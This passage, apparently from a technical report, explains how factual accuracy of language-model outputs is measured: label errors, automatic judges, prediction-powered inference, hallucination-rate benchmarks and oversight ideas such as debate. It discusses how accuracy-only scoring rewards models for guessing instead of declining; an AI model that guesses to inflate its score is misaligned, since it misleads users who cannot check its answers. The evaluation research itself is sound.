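Some facts may also have been marked wrong by mistake. Lin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check samples of the facts marked wrong. The two models found that the document supported 20.5% of those from Qwen without the reasoning prompt and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1, but the labels had left them out. Accepting these verdicts would raise Qwen's precision from 0.421 to 0.54 and GPT-4.1's from 0.307 to 0.42.

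The judging models classified another 20% or so of the "wrong" facts as differences of convention. For example, GPT-4.1 often used a general location relation where the labels used a narrower one for administrative areas. Some of these are still errors under the published definitions of the relations, so they shouldn't all be counted as correct.

A newer set of labels for the same documents suggests a much smaller correction. It adds 4,719 facts but raised Qwen's precision by only about half a point. However, the additions cover only pairs of entities that already had a labelled relation, so they couldn't include relations between entities that the earlier annotators had never linked. The larger estimate could therefore still be right, but no person checked the models' judgments. Qwen's precision might be 42%, based on the labels, or 54%, based on those judgments.

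### Automatic judges

An automatic judge is a program that decides whether an answer is right or whether a passage supports it. Judges are cheap enough to check every fact, so researchers often use them instead of human labels.

Accuracy is easier to measure when a short answer can be compared with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's decisions and disagreed with two. But grading mistakes accounted for more than a quarter of the 56 apparent errors in their quality check, because when nearly all the answers are right, even a few grading mistakes make up a large share of the apparent errors.

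Judging whether evidence supports a statement is harder, and a program that does it well on one collection may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests eight programs that score how well evidence supports a sentence. The simplest counts shared words. BERTScore compares words by meaning, using numerical representations from a language model. An inference model is trained on examples to predict whether one text follows from another, and MiniCheck is trained specifically to check statements against documents. The table gives the AUROC of these four against human labels.

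| Collection | Shared words | BERTScore | Inference model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search answers) | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short quotations) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

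None of the eight stayed close to the best on all of the first four collections, which form the main test. The inference model was best on short claims but barely better than chance on LFQA. Long answers alone can't explain its poor result on LFQA, because the same model was best on HAGRID. The length of the evidence may be responsible, since HAGRID's evidence is short and LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. Ding and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause.

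Past performance was a poor guide to choosing a judge. When Ding and colleagues picked the judge with the best average on three collections and used it on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 below that of the best judge for that collection. Using MiniCheck on every collection would have reduced this gap to 0.044, but a user would have needed the results from all four collections to know that.

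Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model given a suitable prompt, was more dependable, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four collections. But it cost about 100 times as much as the smaller programs and failed to return a usable score for 72 of 480 items.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether such models could replace human labellers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items. They agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47). They matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of the short claims, and on 58% and 63% of the specialist questions. On the search answers, they agreed almost perfectly with each other but differed from the human labels. These figures are rough because each collection had only 40 items, but they are a strong reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that their labels are correct.

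Lin and colleagues had two judges review a sample of disputed entity links. The judges agreed closely that about two thirds of the disputes came from errors in the labels rather than in the extraction. They may well be right, but their agreement doesn't establish it.

The human labels could equally be wrong. On ExpertQA, none of the eight judge programs had an AUROC above 0.62, as one would expect if the labels were noisy or the questions unclear. Researchers use labels and judges to check each other, and a larger test would not remove this circularity. When the two disagree, someone has to read the evidence and decide.

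### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of overall accuracy. Let *t* be the true share of right facts. If the judge passes a share *a* of right facts and a share *b* of wrong ones, the share it passes overall is

*q* = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*), so *t* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of all facts, and earlier tests showed it passes 95% of right facts and 20% of wrong ones. Then *t*, the share of facts that are right, is (0.90 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 93%. Among 1,000 facts, about 933 are right and 67 are wrong. The judge passes about 887 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones, for the observed total of 900. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

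The correction gives a better total without identifying the errors. Of the 100 facts the judge rejects, about 47 are right.

Small errors in the assumed rates have large effects. The estimate falls to 90% if the judge actually passes 98% of correct facts, and rises to 97% if it passes 92%. Testing the judge on 200 correct facts couldn't rule out either value. Uncertainty about *b* matters less here because few facts are wrong. Doubling *b* to 40% lowers the estimate only to 91%. When *a* and *b* are close, the estimate is worthless because the formula divides by a number near zero.

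The rates also have to hold for the facts in question. The inference model in Ding and colleagues' test separated supported from unsupported claims well on one collection and hardly at all on another, so its rates must have differed between the two. A user who applied *a* and *b* from the first collection to the second would get a precise-looking but unfounded number.

### Prediction-powered inference

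A safer method labels a few facts from the same collection and uses the judge only to sharpen the result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The judge assesses every fact, people label a random sample, and the estimate is

*h* + *w*(*J* − *j*),

where *h* is the share of the sample that people find right, *j* is the share of the sample that the judge passes, *J* is the share of the whole collection that it passes, and *w* is a weight.

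Suppose people label 400 of 10,000 facts and find 368 (92%) right. The judge passes 88% of the sample but 90% of the collection, so the sample seems slightly harder than the rest and 92% is probably too low. Adding the full 2-point difference (a weight of 1) raises the estimate to 94%, and adding half of it (a weight of 0.5) raises it to 93%.

A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a random sample, *j* equals *J* on average, so the adjustment averages zero for any judge and any weight fixed in advance. The method also doesn't require assuming that error rates from another collection still apply.

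How much the judge helps depends on its quality and on the weight. Suppose 93% of the facts are right and the judge, as in the last example, passes 95% of right facts and 20% of wrong ones. The 400 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Adding the judge with a weight of 1 leaves the margin at 2.4. With a weight of 0.5, the margin falls to 1.9, the same as about 640 human labels would give without the judge. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels divided by the variance of the verdicts, and it can be estimated from the labelled sample.

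A better judge saves many more labels. If it passed 99% of correct facts and 5% of wrong ones, the same 400 labels, with the best weight, would be as informative as about 1,850 labels without a judge.

The method can't correct errors in the human labels. If 93.3% of the facts are right but people miss a fifth of the wrong ones, the estimate will centre on 94.7%, however good the judge is. As in any audit, the sample has to be random, and facts from the same document provide less information than independent ones. But adding a judge costs little for a company that already audits a random sample, and it makes sense to use the human time to label those few hundred facts carefully.

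### Why guessing needs its own measure

If a benchmark counts only right answers, an uncertain model will score higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know", because some guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring encourages hallucination.

SimpleQA was an early attempt to deal with this. Its grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues combined these results into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They pointed out that this score still rewards some guessing. If a model gets *C* of *N* questions right and attempts *A*, its F-score is 2*C*/(*N* + *A*), and one more guess raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score.

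Two of the models from 2024 show what the single number hides. The figures are percentages of all questions, except for the F-score.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o has the better F-score, but it gave far more wrong answers, and any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its F-score further. Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a penalty of *p* points for each wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Choosing *p* means deciding how harmful an error is, as a reviewer does when setting a threshold.

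Current benchmarks report the two things separately. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, uses SimpleQA-Verified, a revised question set, in English and Arabic. It plots each model's F-score against how often it declines to answer, rather than answering wrongly, when it doesn't get a question right. According to the developers, their own models usually decline in these cases, while two of the three leading models they compared nearly always guess.

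AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and what the company calls the hallucination rate. This rate is the share of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, but was second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

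Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with Astra's rate and the other with Argon's. On the other 400 questions, the first gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 16, and they leave the rest unanswered. When they do answer, the first is right 72% of the time and the second 97%. Their accuracy on the benchmark is the same, but the second is far more useful to someone who can't check the answers.

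A low rate isn't enough either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model with 95% accuracy and a 59% rate answers about 3% of questions wrong, and so does one with 20% accuracy and a 4% rate. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than Argon did, with a rate of 11%, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) still ranks it first on AA-Omniscience.

The company also publishes a combined score from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, the two imaginary models would get 36 and 58.

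In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was 59%, but this doesn't show that guessing became more common again, because the questions had changed in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong, which means that this benchmark had label faults too.

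Different tests can also give very different figures for one model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and that the company later changed the number. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the post showed its best estimates. Even allowing for the few points of noise the company described, 4.2% and 51% can't be measurements of the same thing, so a hallucination rate can't be interpreted without knowing the questions and the denominator.

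These benchmarks mostly test a model's recall, so their rates don't apply to extraction. Extraction involves the same trade-off, though, because a model can leave a field empty or fill it with something plausible. A useful extraction test would report separately how often the model fills fields that are blank in the document. Artificial Analysis now has a benchmark closer to this work, AA-Paperclip, which tests models on making decisions and extracting facts from 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers.

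### Statements that no available expert can check

Benchmarks tend to leave out the statements that are hardest to check. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if it had a single answer that would not change over time, two people gave the same answer, and the evidence came from at least two websites. Goh and Mueller dropped ambiguous fields. These choices are sensible, but the resulting accuracy figures apply to statements that people can easily check, and nobody knows how well they describe harder ones.

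Most extracted facts are easy to verify, because someone can read the passage. Exceptions include a claim that a million-page archive never mentions a certain payment, which no one has time to check; a reading of a contract clause on which lawyers disagree; and a conclusion that combines results from several specialities, for which the right expert may not exist.

Users can check a forecast against what happens, although they may have to wait years. In mathematics and some software, the model can write a formal proof, and a simple program can check every step. This removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. Neither method helps much with the contract clause.

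Another proposal is to break a large claim into pieces that people can check. For the archive, a reviewer could read a random sample of pages and estimate how often the search misses a mention of a payment. That can make the claim more credible, but it can't rule out a single rare mention. Splitting also fails when the error is in how the pieces fit together, as with "412 randomised".

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a person who couldn't judge the question alone. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack, because the opponent only has to find one flaw that the person can recognise. An opponent may help, since people who saw a one-sided explanation in Irons and colleagues' experiment caught only about 40% of wrong answers. But an opponent that shares the first model's misconception won't find the flaw, and a skilful argument for a false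 answer could still win.

The proposal that requires the least work is to ask many models and accept the answers they agree on. Ding and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on this, since their two models agreed strongly with each other even where they differed from the human labels. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

Researchers can test all these methods on questions that experts can answer. They give a question to people without the expertise, hide the experts' answer, and see whether the method leads those people to it. For example, lay readers could use a debate to judge claims about drug trials that specialists have already checked. This test rules out methods that are not worth using on harder questions, but a method that passes might still fail on questions that experts can't answer, where researchers would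 have no reference labels to detect the failure.
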